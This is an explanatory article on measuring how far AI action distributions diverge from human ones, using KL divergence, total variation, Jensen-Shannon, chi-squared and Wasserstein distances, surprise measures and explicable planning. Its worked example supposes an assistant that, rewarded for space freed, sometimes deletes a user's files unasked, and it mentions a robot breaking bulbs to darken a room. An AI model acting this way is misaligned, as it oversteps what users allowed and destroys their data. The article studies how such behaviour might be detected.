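# Divergence between human and AI action distributions as a measure of mismatch, surprise and misalignment

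## Policies and the human behaviour they are compared with

The divergence between human and AI action distributions measures how differently an AI system and a human act. To compute it, one lists the probability that the AI would take each available action in a given situation, does the same for a human, and calculates a distance between the two lists. The usual distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio of the two probabilities. Researchers have read the result as a measure of how unlike a human the AI behaves, how much its behaviour would surprise an observer, and how far it departs from what people want. These readings are not interchangeable, and much of the confusion comes from the word "human", which can refer to several people or to one person in several roles.

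### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. OpenAI's tutorial chapter *Part 1* distinguishes a *state*, which is a complete description of the situation at one moment, from an *observation*, which may leave things out. An *action* is anything the agent can decide to do in that situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) notes that an action can be as small as a torque on a robot's joint or as large as a command that starts a whole routine. Anyone comparing human and AI behaviour must first fix the list of actions, and the measured divergence will not include differences in behaviour that the list does not distinguish.

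A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each state. The probability that an agent with policy π takes action a in state s is written π(a | s). The probabilities for a given state add up to 1 and form the *action distribution* in that state. A rule that always picks the same action is also a policy, which gives that action a probability of 1 and all others 0. A language model can be treated as a policy by taking the prompt as the state and the response as the action. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) represents a model this way, as a set of probabilities for responses given a prompt.

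A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. Its probability is the probability of the first state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next state. Two agents with the same policy can therefore produce quite different trajectories if the environment responds to them differently. An observer who knows the policy perfectly will still be wrong about the trajectory if she is wrong about how the environment responds.

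*Reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, and *return* is the total over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. In Santana's example, a rabbit on a grid of four cells moves east for a reward of 0, north to a carrot for +10, and then west into a hazard for −100. Without discounting, the return is −90. With a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies the second reward by 0.9 and the third by 0.9², it is −72. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected return.

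Another of Santana's small examples compares two policies in a state from which only three trajectories can follow, with returns of 5, 10 and −5. The first policy produces these trajectories in 10, 30 and 60 runs out of a hundred, and the second in 20, 70 and 10. Their expected returns are 0.5 and 7.5. The policies differ only in how often they produce each trajectory, so someone who watched a single run of each could easily see no difference.

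The definition of a policy does not involve reward. This is convenient when comparing an AI with a person, because we can count what people do even though we can't look up the reward they are acting on.

### Three things called the human policy

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021), a survey of robots that can explain their behaviour, points out that neither a person nor anyone else can directly observe that person's internal policy. A "human policy" is therefore a description from outside, and a probability of 0.70 in it is ambiguous. It can mean that a particular person would take the action seven times in ten, or that seven people in ten would take it. The figures tend to come from many people, since a given person often meets a given situation only once.

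Settling all that still leaves open what the description describes. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a drone flying to a destination. In calm weather it would fly almost straight, but today a heavy wind makes a curved path the best route. A woman watching doesn't know about the wind, so she expects a nearly straight path.

The "human" action in this wind could be any of three things. The observer is not a pilot, so if she had the controls, she would probably land in the nearest field when the drone started to drift. She expects the drone itself to fly straight. An experienced pilot with a wind gauge, whom she would trust with the drone, would fly the curve.

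The *human policy*, in the plain sense, is what a human or a population of humans would actually do. Divergence from it is *mismatch*, meaning that the AI behaves unlike people. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *mini-psych-agent*. They put language-model agents through 25 psychological tasks, including memory tests and risk games, each with data from more than 500 human participants. A model trained on the human choices assigns a probability to every choice the agent makes, and the agent scores as human-like when those probabilities are high. A mismatch is not bad in itself. An agent that remembers a sequence better than people do is mismatched, and so is a drone that declines to land in a field. The score is also an imperfect measure of likeness. When Cao and colleagues gave their agents an external memory, the score rose mainly because the agents' choices became more predictable,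 not because they became more human-like.

The *expected policy* is what a human observer expects the AI to do, and divergence from it is *surprise*. Surprise has an exact definition in information theory, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) interprets the KL divergence as an observer's mean excess surprise. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book about machines that plan with a human observer in mind, uses two separate models of the human side, one of the observer's own goals and capabilities and one of what she believes the robot's to be. She could carry out a plan based on the first model, but a plan based on the second is only what she expects of the robot, and the robot may be unable to carry it out, for example if she expects it to fly straight through a gale. When the user and the robot have different tasks or abilities, *Explainable Autonomous Robots* likewise replaces the user's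 own policy with the one the user expects from the robot.

Surprise doesn't show whether an action is good or bad either. In the book's example, a toddler surprises onlookers by making the optimal chess move. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a harmful surprise. A robot ordered to darken a room could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and under some conditions breaking the bulbs is the best plan by the robot's own objective.

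Finally, a *trusted policy* is one that people can rely on to avoid the outcomes they fear. It is usually a human policy too, but somebody has chosen the humans for the purpose. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives randomly sampled humans as an example and adds that the trust only has to cover the particular bad outcomes at issue. Random people would fly the drone badly, but very few would steer it into a crowd on purpose.

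Those who treat a divergence as a sign of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour contrary to what the human wants, need something like a trusted policy to compare the AI with. But what a user wants is not a policy, and a trusted person's conduct is at best a stand-in for it. A drone that found a better route than its pilot's would diverge from her without harming anyone, so deciding whether a difference is a fault takes a separate argument. Someone also has to decide whom to trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, in discussing a related scheme in which an agent picks at random among good-enough actions from such a distribution.

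In the wind example, a drone that flies the curve does what the pilot would do, but not what the observer would do or expects it to do. If the drone tries to fly straight, the pilot sees the mistake from the start, while the observer notices nothing odd until the drone hits a tree.

Because none of these policies is available as a table of action probabilities, in practice researchers compute the divergence from a *reference policy*, usually a model trained on human data, and hope that it resembles the policy they had in mind. Cohen and colleagues distinguish the trusted policy from the model that predicts it, because an agent can stay close to the model and still behave very differently from the people the model is meant to predict.

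### Where the idea came from

The oldest source of this comparison is imitation learning. An expert demonstrates a task, and the discrepancy between her behaviour and the agent's supplies the learning signal, where reinforcement learning would use a reward. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a model learns to predict the expert's action in each state of the demonstrations. The first stage of language-model training is much the same on a vast scale, with the model learning to predict human writing. This training reduces the model's divergence from humans, because the average surprise it minimises equals a KL divergence plus a constant that the model cannot affect, as *Math for AI safety* explains.

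In robot planning, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a robot should minimise a weighted sum of its plan's cost and the distance between that plan and the one the human expects. Because the expected plan can't be observed directly, they asked people to watch a plan unfold and label each action with the task it seemed to serve, leaving actions that made no sense to them unlabelled. They then trained a model to predict the labels. A year later, *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) learned a score from human feedback on such distances and tested it on a simulated car and a physical delivery robot. In the user studies, the resulting plans scored higher than the optimal plans on explicability, meaning how well behaviour matches what an observer expects. Gong and Zhang later replaced the distance between two plans with a KL divergence between two distributions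 of trajectories, which better suits uncertain environments, where the same policy can produce many different trajectories.

After a language model's predictive stage, developers train it further on a reward that never quite matches what they want. To limit how far this training changes the model's behaviour, they subtract a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy, or cap the divergence at a fixed amount. Cohen and colleagues list examples from 2017 onwards, starting with work by Jaques and colleagues, and name ChatGPT as the most prominent. The practice became so common that *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) could treat a KL limit around a reference policy as the general setting of alignment.

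The divergence penalty is based on the principle in the title of Cohen and colleagues' paper, "don't do anything I wouldn't do". The "I" should be someone trustworthy, but the formula uses a model of text written by many kinds of people, not all of them trustworthy.

### A full disk

A user's disk is nearly full, and she asks an AI assistant to free some space without saying which files she can spare. The assistant sees the request, the disk and a list of files with their dates. The situation also includes which of those files she would miss, but the assistant cannot observe this.

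The assistant can ask her which files may go, move old files to an archive, or delete them without asking. If it asks and she says last year's downloads can go, deleting them is a new decision in a new state, with its own probabilities.

| Action | Human policy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which files may go | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Archive old files | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Delete old files | 0.01 | 0.10 |

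The figures are invented. The human column describes what people would do in the assistant's place. Out of a hundred who got this request from a colleague, seventy would ask, twenty-nine would archive and one would delete. The actions rank in the same order in the AI column, so anyone who compared only the most likely action would find human and AI in full agreement. An assistant might come to act like this if its developer rewarded it for gigabytes freed, since it would get no reward for asking a question.

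The human column need not match what this particular user expects. If her previous assistant always archived without asking, a question would surprise her. The column may not be a policy to trust, either. A careful system administrator might never delete a colleague's files unasked, and so would have a 0 where the human column has 0.01. Using 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 as a record of the user's expectations, or as a model of trustworthy conduct, requires a further assumption about that user or about people in general.

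## KL divergence and other distances between two policies

In the disk-space example, human and AI differ by 20 percentage points on asking, 11 on archiving and 9 on deleting. A measure of divergence turns these three gaps into one number, and common measures weight the gaps very differently. The gap on deletion is the smallest of the three as a difference in probabilities but by far the largest as a ratio, since the AI deletes ten times as often as people do.

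### KL divergence in a single state

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence in 1951 for the problem of discrimination, which means telling from data which of two populations the data came from. An older name for it is "information for discrimination", according to *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. For one state, the definition is

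KL(AI || human) = Σ AI(a) × ln( AI(a) / human(a) )

where AI(a) and human(a) are the probabilities of action a under the two policies, and the sum runs over all available actions. For KL(human || AI) the two policies trade places throughout. This is the whole calculation for the full disk:

| Action | ln(AI / human) | Term when averaging over the AI's actions | Term when averaging over the human's actions |
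|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | −0.3365 | −0.1682 | 0.2355 |
| Archive | 0.3216 | 0.1286 | −0.0933 |
| Delete | 2.3026 | 0.2303 | −0.0230 |
| Total | | 0.1907 | 0.1192 |

KL(AI || human) is about 0.191 nats and KL(human || AI) is about 0.119 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the larger figure would be 0.275 bits.

The KL divergence is never negative, even though some of its terms can be. The natural logarithm of a number is at most that number minus one. This holds for the ratio human/AI, so it also holds when both sides are averaged over the AI's actions. The average of the ratio minus one is zero or less because each column of probabilities adds up to 1. The average of ln(human/AI), which is minus the KL divergence, is therefore zero or less too. The divergence is zero only when the two columns are identical.

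The two directions differ because they weight the same log ratios by different probabilities. Deletion has the largest log ratio in the table. The AI deletes in 10% of cases, so KL(AI || human) weights that ratio by 0.10, and deletion is its largest term. People delete in 1% of cases, so the deletion term in KL(human || AI) is close to zero. KL(AI || human) is therefore large when the AI does things that people almost never do.

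KL(human || AI) is large when the AI rarely does what people often do. Suppose another assistant archives 98 times in 100, asks once and deletes once. It deletes no more often than people do, but it rarely asks, which 70 people in 100 would do. Its KL(human || AI) is 2.62 nats, while its KL(AI || human) is only 1.15.

Training a language model uses both directions of KL divergence. Learning to predict human writing lowers KL(human || AI), which is large when the model gives very low probability to things people commonly write. In later training, developers usually penalize KL(AI || reference), which can stay small even if the model drops much of the human repertoire. If people ask 70% of the time, an assistant that always asks has a KL(AI || human) of ln(1/0.70), or 0.357 nats, but its KL(human || AI) is infinite because it gives zero probability to everything else people do.

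### The number as evidence

Kullback and Leibler's original problem also gives the number a concrete interpretation. Suppose a supervisor reads a log of what happened to a user's files. She knows both columns of probabilities, but not whether the AI or a human colleague handled the request, and she starts with even odds. Each action in the log multiplies the odds in favour of the AI by the AI's probability of that action divided by the human's. A question multiplies the odds by 0.71, an archived folder by 1.38 and a deletion by 10.

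The logarithm of this multiplier is the log-likelihood ratio. *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026) shows that its average is KL(AI || human) when the data come from the AI and minus KL(human || AI) when they come from the human. Each action therefore adds an average of 0.191 nats of evidence for the AI if the AI is acting, and subtracts an average of 0.119 nats if the human is. The supervisor could expect odds of 20 to 1 for the AI after about 16 unrelated requests if the AI was handling them, but she would need about 25 to reach the same odds for a human if a human was.

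Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, explains KL in much the same way, by asking how probable a large body of data would be if a given model had generated it. If a hundred human decisions come out exactly as the human column predicts, with seventy questions, twenty-nine archives and one deletion, the AI's policy gives that record a probability about 150,000 times smaller than the human policy does. That factor is e^(100 × 0.119).

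These are averages, and the evidence in a single log can favour the wrong source. Half of the AI's decisions are questions, and every question is evidence for the human. Deletions supply about 64% of the evidence for the AI on average, and archived folders supply the rest. The AI deletes nothing in about 35% of ten-request logs, and on average those logs lead the supervisor to slightly favour the human, even though the AI did all the work. Samandar and colleagues point out that, in general, KL gives the mean of the log-likelihood ratio but not its spread, so it does not determine how often the evidence will favour the wrong source.

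No particular value of KL therefore marks the point where two policies become distinguishable. Samandar and colleagues found that researchers in and around cosmology used quite different cut-offs. Some who test theories about the shape of the universe count 1 nat as detectable, while others expect detection to be very difficult below about 4.6. Dark matter researchers use limits such as 0.1 and 1 for another purpose. Samandar and colleagues conclude that these cut-offs cannot be carried over from one analysis to the next, because they apply to different distributions and different questions. The same is true when comparing policies, so someone who reports a divergence of 0.191 nats should also report which actions produced it.

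### When a probability is zero

Suppose the careful system administrator, who never deletes unasked, asks with probability 0.70 and archives with probability 0.30. The AI sometimes deletes unasked, so calculating KL(AI || administrator) involves dividing by zero. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives the usual convention that an action contributes nothing if the first policy never takes it, and infinity if the first policy sometimes takes it but the second never does. KL(AI || administrator) is therefore infinite. KL(administrator || AI) is 0.149 nats, because the administrator never deletes unasked and that action therefore contributes nothing.

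An infinite divergence makes sense as a measure of evidence, because the administrator never deletes unasked, so one such deletion proves that she wasn't the one acting. It is less useful as a measure of how different the two policies are. An AI that deletes unasked once in a billion requests and an AI that does so every time are both infinitely far from her. The infinity also depends on whether her probability of deleting unasked is truly zero, or whether nobody happened to do it while the researchers were collecting data.

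### Total variation

*Total variation*, the simplest alternative to KL, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. In the disk-space example, it is ½ × (0.20 + 0.11 + 0.09) = 0.20. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies with no action in common.

Gibbs and Su list several equivalent definitions of total variation. One is the largest difference between the two policies in the probability of any event. Here that event is "does something to the files without asking", which has a probability of 0.50 for the AI and 0.30 for people, so the distance is 0.20. Total variation is also the lowest rate of disagreement that any pairing of human and AI decisions can achieve. With a hundred decisions from each, at most eighty pairs could match. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the corresponding formula, one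 minus the overlap of the two distributions.

Total variation, unlike KL, also determines how often the supervisor can correctly guess from a single action whether a human or the AI took it. If a fair coin decided who handled the request, her best rule is to guess "human" when she sees a question and "AI" otherwise. She will be right 60% of the time, which is one half plus half of the total variation of 0.20.

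Deletion contributes 0.045 to the total of 0.20, less than asking or archiving does. It would contribute only slightly more if people deleted once in a million requests instead of once in a hundred.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Adding KL's two directions together gives a symmetric measure called the Jeffreys divergence, which is 0.310 here. It is infinite whenever either direction is. Lin introduced the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* in 1991 to avoid infinite values, according to *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010).

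The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both policies with their midpoint, the action distribution that would result if a fair coin chose between the human and the AI for each request. The midpoint gives probability 0.60 to asking, 0.345 to archiving and 0.055 to deleting. The KL divergence of the AI's policy from the midpoint is 0.028 nats, and that of the human's is 0.040 nats. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is their average, about 0.034 nats.

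The midpoint includes every action that either policy takes, so the calculation never divides by zero. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) gives a short proof that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, about 0.693 nats. Neither policy can give an action more than twice the probability that the midpoint gives it, so no log ratio can exceed ln 2. With base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1 bit, and the divergence in the disk-space example is 0.049 bits. The supervisor therefore learns an average of 0.049 bits about who is acting from a single action, out of the one bit she would need to be certain.

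A fixed scale makes it easier to set a threshold. Sepúlveda-Fontaine and Amigó (2026), in *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to decide whether a human or an AI should act when both have proposed an action. They count how often each has chosen each action in a given state, then compare the divergence between the two sets of frequencies with two thresholds. The human and the AI count as agreeing if the divergence is below the lower threshold and as disagreeing if it is above the upper one. A rule specific to the situation applies in between. They chose this measure because it is symmetric and bounded, so the same thresholds can work in every state. They call it a proxy for policy misalignment, "not ... a welfare functional".

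That reservation matters in the full-disk example. If scores below 0.1 counted as agreement, the AI's score of 0.049 would count, and so would the 0.067 it scores against the administrator who never deletes anything. Even a serious action, if it is rare, can add very little to a measure that compares both policies with their midpoint.

### Chi-squared divergence

The *chi-squared divergence* squares each difference and divides it by the human probability before adding up. Asking contributes 0.20²/0.70 = 0.057, archiving 0.11²/0.29 = 0.042 and deleting 0.09²/0.01 = 0.81. The total is about 0.909, and deletion makes up 89% of it. Like KL, the chi-squared divergence depends on the order of the policies, and Gibbs and Su warn that authors differ in which order they use. If one divides by the AI's probabilities instead, the result is 0.191. (The resemblance to the KL figure is a coincidence.)

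To make KL and chi-squared easy to compare, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write each as an average, over the AI's behaviour, of a penalty that depends only on the log ratio. As the log ratio grows, the KL penalty grows linearly and the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially. If the penalties are scaled to be zero for an action equally likely under both policies, each deletion in the disk-space example has a penalty of 1.4 under KL and 8.1 under chi-squared. If people deleted once in a thousand requests instead of once in a hundred, the penalties would be 3.6 and 98.

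This form also lets us calculate deletion's share of the KL divergence. The raw terms in the earlier table don't give a meaningful share, because some are negative and the deletion term alone is larger than the total. The next table gives deletion's share for each measure and shows how the total changes as humans delete less often, with the freed probability going to archiving and the AI's policy unchanged.

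| Measure | Humans delete 1 time in 100 | Share due to deletion | 1 time in 1,000 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the AI's actions | 0.191 | 74% | 0.409 | infinite |
| KL over the human's actions | 0.119 | 56% | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 22.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.034 | 63% | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Chi-squared | 0.909 | 89% | 9.892 | infinite |

Total variation does not change. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL guarantees a small total variation. The last column shows that KL can be large even when total variation is small.

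There is little evidence that chi-squared works better than KL in practice when applied to action distributions, although it looks like the natural choice for someone worried about rare, drastic actions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents in five environments on a flawed reward, with a penalty for diverging from a base policy, and then measured how the agents did on the true reward. When the penalty applied to action distributions, chi-squared did better in two environments (simulated traffic control and language-model training) and KL did better in the other three. Most of the differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The gains were larger when the penalty instead compared how often the policies reached each state.

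Chi-squared is also the measure most sensitive to errors in the human column. If a deletion rate is listed as 0.001 when it should be 0.01, the chi-squared value is wrong by a factor of eleven.

### Wasserstein distance

None of these measures accounts for how close one action is to another. Suppose a human driver always steers 2.0 degrees to the left on one bend and an AI always steers 2.1. They never take the same action, so the total variation is 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, and KL and chi-squared are infinite. All four values would be the same if the AI steered 90 degrees to the left.

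The *Wasserstein distance* distinguishes these cases, but it requires a specified distance between every two actions. To calculate it, we move probability between actions until the human policy matches the AI's, multiply each amount moved by the distance it travels, and take the smallest possible total. For the two drivers, it is 0.1 degrees in one case and 88 in the other. It is useful when actions lie on a scale, such as steering angles, doses or prices, and a near miss should count for much less than a large departure.

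Asking, archiving and deleting have no natural distances between them, so someone has to choose the distances. One choice puts asking and archiving 1 unit apart, because the user can easily undo an archive, and puts deleting 10 units from both. Turning the human policy into the AI's requires moving 0.11 of probability from asking to archiving and 0.09 from asking to deleting. The distance between the policies is therefore 0.11 × 1 + 0.09 × 10 = 1.01.

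Two other assistants each ask only half the time. When people would have asked but the assistant doesn't, one archives and the other deletes. Both have a total variation of 0.20 from the human policy, but their Wasserstein distances are 0.20 and 2.0 respectively. The second is the largest possible for that total variation, because according to *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* the Wasserstein distance can't exceed total variation multiplied by the greatest distance between any two actions. When every pair of distinct actions is a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes.

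In *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) tried the Wasserstein distance as a substitute for KL when training image generators, arguing that it is smoother and takes geometry into account. But images, like file operations, have no built-in measure of how far apart they are, so someone has to choose the distances beforehand, and the result can be no better than that choice.

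### Swapping the labels

Gibbs and Su point out that KL, total variation and chi-squared belong to one family, the *f-divergences*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also an f-divergence. For each action, an f-divergence applies a fixed function to the ratio of the two policies' probabilities and multiplies the result by the second policy's probability. It then sums these values over all actions. Renaming the actions doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only their probabilities.

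Swapping the labels "archive" and "delete" in both columns leaves these distances unchanged but makes the AI's user far worse off. People now delete 29 times in a hundred and archive once, while the AI deletes 40 times and archives 10. The AI therefore deletes files unasked in four requests out of ten, up from one in ten. KL is still 0.191 in one direction and 0.119 in the other, total variation 0.20, the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.034 and the chi-squared divergence 0.909. The supervisor can also tell the AI from the human exactly as well as before, though archiving a folder is now a stronger sign of the AI than deleting one.

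A harmless assistant can diverge more from human behavior than a harmful one. The assistant that always asks never loses a file, but its KL(AI || human) is 0.357 nats, against 0.191 for the one that deletes in a tenth of cases. Its total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are larger too. Only chi-squared is higher for the assistant that deletes (0.909 against 0.429), because people rarely delete files. If people often deleted files and hardly ever asked, chi-squared would be highest for an assistant that asked.

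The Wasserstein distance does change when the labels change, from 1.01 to 1.19, because deletion keeps its distance of 10 from every other action. It still doesn't measure harm, because the 10, which was a human judgement about deletion, applies equally to moving towards deletion and moving away from it. If the original human and AI columns are swapped, people delete one time in ten and the AI one time in a hundred. The distance is again 1.01, although the AI is now more careful with the files than people are.

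## Surprise and the observer's expectations

Suppose the user with the full disk expects her assistant to behave the way people do. Her expected policy is then the human column (0.70, 0.29 and 0.01), and we can calculate from it how much each action surprises her.

### Surprisal and entropy

The *surprisal* of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to it. For this user, a question from the assistant has a surprisal of 0.357 nats, an archived folder 1.238 and a deletion 4.605. Surprisal is zero for an event she was certain of and has no upper limit. The surprisals of independent events add up, so two deletions in separate requests have a total surprisal of 9.21 nats.

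The assistant's average surprisal, weighted by how often it takes each action, is 0.50 × 0.357 + 0.40 × 1.238 + 0.10 × 4.605 = 1.134 nats. Information theorists call this average the *cross-entropy*.

Part of it has nothing to do with wrong expectations. Even a user who knew the AI's policy exactly couldn't tell which action would come next. Her average surprisal would be the *entropy* of that policy, 0.50 × 0.693 + 0.40 × 0.916 + 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.943 nats. The rest is the KL divergence. The log ratio ln(AI(a) / human(a)) is the surprisal of an action for our user minus its surprisal for someone who knows the AI's policy, and averaging over the AI's actions gives

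KL(AI || human) = average surprisal of the AI's actions − entropy of the AI's policy

In the example this is 1.134 − 0.943 = 0.191 nats, the figure from the direct calculation.

It is tempting to drop the entropy and use average surprisal alone, which is easier to estimate. The next table shows what goes wrong.

| Who handles the request | Average surprisal | Entropy | KL from the human policy |
|---|---|---|---|
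| The AI in the example | 1.134 | 0.943 | 0.191 |
| A human colleague | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0 |
| An assistant that always asks | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |

The assistant that always asks has the highest KL divergence but the lowest average surprisal, lower even than a real colleague's. Training an assistant only to lower its average surprisal would produce this one, because mixing actions can't bring the average below that of always taking the least surprising action. Cao and colleagues' agents with an external memory improved their human-likeness score in much the same way, by becoming more predictable.

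Whether this is a fault depends on what the number is for. A user who wants no surprises may be happy with an assistant that always asks, but the number would mislead someone who wants the assistant to act with the same variety as a person.

Surprisal is also an imperfect model of how surprised people feel. Earlier experiments found that people report no surprise when the most likely outcome occurs, but the most expected action here still has a surprisal of 0.357 nats. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) cites those experiments and proposes *residual information*, the surprisal of what happened minus the surprisal of the most likely outcome. By this measure, asking a question scores 0, archiving a folder 0.881 and deleting 4.248. The problem in the table remains, because the assistant that always asks now has an average of exactly zero.

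### Surprise as a change in belief

Surprisal depends only on how improbable an observation was, while *Bayesian surprise* measures how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs. *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (Itti and Baldi, 2005) defines it as the KL divergence of the observer's beliefs after the observation from those before it.

Take the supervisor who reads the log of file operations, starting with even odds, and let her see one action.

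| Action in the log | Her new probability that it was the AI | Surprisal | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.417 | 0.511 | 0.014 |
| Archive | 0.580 | 1.064 | 0.013 |
| Delete | 0.909 | 2.900 | 0.389 |

An archived folder has twice the surprisal of a question but slightly less Bayesian surprise, because she learns slightly less from it about who is acting. The average of the last column over all the actions she might see is 0.034 nats, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies.

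A very rare event may not change an observer's beliefs. If both the AI and the colleague report a failing disk once in a thousand requests, such a report has a surprisal of 6.9 nats and a Bayesian surprise of zero. Itti and Baldi give the example of a light that blinks continually. Each flash stands out from its surroundings, but after a moment the viewer learns nothing new from it. In a 2009 journal version, they state the general principle that observations are surprising only if they substantially change beliefs, however rare they are.

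To test the idea, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching 50 video clips, and calculated how surprising each part of the picture was. Of 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places more surprising than average, as did 84% of those to places that all four viewers of a clip looked at together. Surprise predicted gaze better than contrast, motion and the other measures they tried. But their measure modelled beliefs about small patches of colour and movement, so the experiment gives little evidence about how people react when an agent does something unexpected.

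Bayesian surprise also has a weakness. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) notes that an observer with a lot of past data hardly changes her beliefs, and may dismiss a meaningful event as an anomaly. If the supervisor had begun 99.9% sure that a human was at work, a deletion would still have a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but its Bayesian surprise would fall from 0.389 to 0.014. Similarly, if she had seen an assistant behave well for a long time, the first sign of trouble would produce little Bayesian surprise.

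### Surprise on the road

Researchers have applied these measures most directly to driving, because road users depend on predicting each other. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo, which operates driverless cars, includes avoiding surprising other road users in its principles of good driving.

To make the observer's expectations explicit, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo used a neural network trained on real traffic. The network predicts a probability distribution over another vehicle's position at each moment in the near future. For surprisal, they compared a vehicle's position with the prediction the network had made one second earlier. For Bayesian surprise, they compared two predictions about the same moment, one made two seconds after the other. These prior and posterior beliefs are about where the vehicle will be, whereas Itti and Baldi used beliefs about which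 hypothesis is true.

A change in prediction can reveal trouble early. When a driver brakes hard, her car is at first almost where everyone expected it to be, but where they expect it to be a moment later has already changed a lot.

Both measures have practical faults. Positions are continuous, so calculating surprisal requires dividing the road into bins, and surprisal grows without limit as the bins get smaller. KL divergence and residual information avoid this because they use ratios, in which the bin size cancels out. Bayesian surprise can be positive even when the news is unsurprising. If a car has driven for some time with its turn signal on, the driver may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten the signal. People expect both, so neither should surprise them, but learning which is true still changes the prediction and produces a positive KL divergence. To fix this, Dinparastdjadid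 and colleagues propose *antithesis*, which sums the KL terms only over outcomes that were less likely than average before and have since become more likely.

They tried all four measures on two recorded events, a car that suddenly cut in front of another and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than Bayesian surprise did, as they had intended. They had picked both events for being surprising, and they didn't check the scores against the reactions of actual drivers. The observer in these calculations is the network, and a different observer gives different scores. *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, a thesis from Chalmers University, computes the same four measures for an observer who expects every vehicle to keep its current velocity.

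Other researchers have asked the reverse question, how much an automated car might surprise the people near it. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) uses estimates of this surprise to find driving recordings in which road users interact, since most recordings are uneventful and make poor tests. The paper's best measure correlated at above 0.82 with a model trained on human judgements of which scenes were interactive.

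*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes scoring a vehicle's predictability by the distance, for instance the KL divergence, between its trajectories and large datasets of human driving. This distance measures mismatch, and it measures surprise only if other road users expect an automated car to drive like a person. Someone who has learned that driverless cars stop for every pedestrian at the kerb will be surprised by one that doesn't, even if most human drivers wouldn't stop either.

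### From expected plans to expected trajectories

An agent can also consider the observer's expectations when it chooses what to do. Early work on explicability, the match between behaviour and expectations, compared two plans.

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi et al., 2016) starts from two models of the same task. One describes what the robot can actually do and at what cost, and the other describes what the human thinks it can do. The expected plans are those with the lowest cost in the human's model. The paper compares the robot's plan with these expected plans using three distances, based on the actions in each plan, the causal links between successive actions, and the sequence of states.

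No single distance is enough to capture how explicable a plan is. In a simulated car domain used by Kulkarni and colleagues, one plan switches on the left signal and then moves left in three steps, while another makes the same moves and signals afterwards. The action distance between the two is zero because they contain the same actions, but only the first makes sense to other drivers. The researchers therefore asked 20 licensed drivers to mark each action in a set of plans as explicable or not, and trained a model to predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances.

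The human's model came from a questionnaire that asked drivers how an automated car should behave. It used the majority answer to each question and left out two questions on which the drivers were split. Ten people then scored the explicable plan above the lowest-cost plan in all 13 test problems, including seven in which the explicable plan had a higher cost.

This works only when the world is predictable enough for a plan to fix what happens.

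### Explicable Policy Search

Gong and Zhang designed Explicable Policy Search for uncertain environments. It again involves two models of the task. The agent has a reward set by its engineers and acts in the real world, with its real *dynamics*, meaning the probabilities of what happens next after each action. The observer has her own idea of the reward and her own belief about the dynamics, and her expected policy follows from these. The agent knows neither of them at the start. It looks for the policy that maximises

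average discounted reward − λ × KL(agent's trajectories || expected trajectories)

where λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to bring the divergence down by one nat.

The divergence covers whole trajectories because the observer can be wrong about the world as well as about the agent's choices. A trajectory's log probability is a sum over its steps, so each step adds to the divergence both the KL between the real and expected actions and the KL between the real and expected outcomes.

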